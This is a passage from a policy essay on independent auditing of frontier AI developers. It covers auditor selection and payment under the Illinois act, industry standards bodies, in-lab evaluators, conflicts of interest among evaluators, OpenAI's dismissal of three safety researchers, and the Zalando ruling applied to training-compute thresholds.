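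The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to assess are ready. An early start could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all its deadlines without an audit report.

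| | Reformed system in the Gujarat trial | Illinois from 2028 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool, at first a flat fee | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Presumably the company, which does the hiring |
| Standard | Legal pollution limits | The act, including the developer's own framework | The company's internal controls |
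| Access | Visits in three seasons to take samples | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No specific terms |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The public and state officials, with redactions | An independent committee of the board |

A company probably can't use the Joint Commitment to comply with the Illinois act, because the commitment is voluntary and so doesn't require audits. The act lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved, but only if it requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own.

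Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model without creating a new tax. Its emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the act. The legislature could extend those fees to pay for the audits and let the agency choose each auditor from a qualified list. The companies would pay the same amount but could no longer replace a strict auditor.

### A shared industry standard

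The six companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, according to Mascellino. These meetings could grow into an industry standards body. A shared standard would make audits comparable, and no single company could rewrite it after a bad result, but the companies under audit would still be the ones setting it.

The voting rule would greatly affect the result. Suppose six companies discuss the minimum time for a hacking test, and the longest times they would accept are 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 hours. If every company has a veto, the standard can't exceed 10 hours. If four votes are enough, it could be as high as 40. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to take over the British government's test network, so even a 40-hour test could miss such an ability.

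The Frontier Model Forum's brief on counting training compute is a precedent for a lenient industry standard. On Casper and colleagues' reading, it would let developers leave out the compute used to train teacher models. Companies may also fail to agree on a standard. A White House official complained in September that the leading developers "haven't agreed on anything", as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

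To make the standard independent, a body would need members from outside the industry with enough votes to affect its decisions, and funding that a displeased company could not withdraw. It would also need the power to decide who may audit. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a non-profit board that decides who can audit American public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in support of such a rule.

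### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would put evaluators inside the leading labs and require risk assessments and outside testing. The main advantage of having evaluators inside the labs is that they could see a training run go wrong and ask about it the same day, whereas a yearly auditor in Illinois might first see a model months after its release.

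A law based on the proposal would have to settle who picks the evaluators, who pays them, what standard they apply and who reads their reports. If the lab decided all four, the evaluators would resemble the internal team in the Joint Commitment. They would also work every day beside people whose projects they might have to stop, and could come to share those people's outlook.

America's nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every working nuclear power plant. It chooses and employs them, and moves them to another site after seven years at most. They apply federal safety rules, report to the regulator, and can walk through the plant without an appointment. The plants' owners pay for the system through fees to the regulator, but they cannot dismiss an inspector. A similar system would work fairly well for AI labs, except that AI evaluators would lack the detailed rules that nuclear inspectors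 apply.

### Too few auditors, and immature methods

The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that no licence, register or disciplinary board exists to define this competence, so the profession the act describes doesn't exist yet. They founded a company that offers such audits, which gives them a business interest, but their description of the gap is accurate.

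They see two main groups of candidates. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard, but would need to add AI expertise. Specialist evaluators understand the models, but mostly test them rather than check whether companies comply with rules. Malackowski and Malackowski add that many of these evaluators have research ties to the developers, and say the act forbids such ties. This overstates the act, which forbids a financial interest, and an unpaid research partnership isn't obviously one.

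The methods are immature too. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models write insecure software or how much their answers vary from one prompt to another. Booz Allen also sells evaluations, so it gains if people doubt its competitors. But Syphard's criticism is consistent with developers' own benchmark scores, and even an independent auditor who relies on a narrow test will repeat its mistakes.

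These problems don't justify waiting for the profession to mature. Malackowski and Malackowski note that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894, when electricity was causing fires and nobody had agreed on how to test it. Illinois has given auditors until 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit first. If auditors published the methods they used in practice audits, others could find the weaknesses before the results had legal consequences.

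### Alleged ties to a movement and to the labs

Some White House officials and AI executives distrust the existing evaluators. Critics have singled out people at METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. The critics also object to ties with the companies METR examines. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

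According to Curi, METR says that it takes no money from the leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to evaluating its models.

The two allegations imply opposite biases, since an evaluator influenced by the movement would presumably exaggerate danger, while one close to the companies would play it down. Neither tie is evidence that a particular finding is wrong, and METR refuses lab money, so it avoids the conflict of interest that distorted the audits in Gujarat. But the reply about timing is only partly reassuring, because a couple may know about a possible appointment before it happens. Evaluators should disclose such ties, as the Illinois act will require of auditors, and let someone else repeat the most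 important measurements.

The alternatives so far are less convincing. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but competitors would have a reason to find fault with those models and to learn each other's secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Nobody seems to doubt his independence, but one person can't audit six companies.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

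An outside evaluator also depends on the company's staff, who know which tests went badly and which records to ask for. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

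The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Unreleased models and security flaws are sensitive, so a company can reasonably limit what its staff send to outsiders, even to an evaluator it has invited in. A researcher could break such a rule while trying to give the evaluator an accurate picture. Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished the researcher for being candid.

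Regardless of who is right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator may be more cautious in answering the next evaluator's questions, or may send the questions to a lawyer first. The evaluator would then get accurate but incomplete answers, and might not notice that anything was missing.

The audit provisions in the Illinois act entitle the auditor to materials but don't mention interviews. The act forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose violations. But a researcher may think a test was too easy, which an auditor ought to hear, without having a violation to disclose. A law could let auditors interview staff in private and protect what employees tell them in good faith, while allowing the company to set rules for handling the most sensitive technical details.

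### When a company cannot separate its figures

A regulator can sometimes settle a disputed number without an auditor by deciding in advance who loses if the company can't support its figure. The EU's General Court did this in *Zalando v Commission*, a judgment of 3 September 2025 about how many people use a website.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells both its own goods and other sellers' goods on its site, but only the other sellers' part counts as a platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count, a figure it estimated from the other sellers' share of sales by value.

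The estimate was weak because someone can look at another seller's shoes without buying them. To fall below the threshold, Zalando needed to show that more than 38 million users, or 46% of the total, had not seen the other sellers' offers. It could not separate the users who had seen them from those who hadn't. The court held that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as having seen them, so Zalando stayed in the strictest class. It said it would appeal.

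The same approach could help with training compute. The hypothetical company whose chips performed 1.09 × 10^25 operations could report 9.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, by leaving out calculations that it had repeated to save memory. If regulators applied the court's reasoning, they would count all 1.09 × 10^25 operations unless the company's records showed which ones were repeated. The company would then have a reason to keep good records, whereas under the Commission's current guidelines a rough estimate may be enough.

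The judgment interprets a different law, so it doesn't bind the Commission or the courts on the AI Act. The approach also needs a total that everyone accepts, such as Zalando's 83 million users. It can't reveal a training run that a company has hidden, or settle whether a model is dangerous. If a company does produce a breakdown from records that only it holds, the dispute shifts to whether the breakdown is accurate, and someone with access to those records would have to check it.
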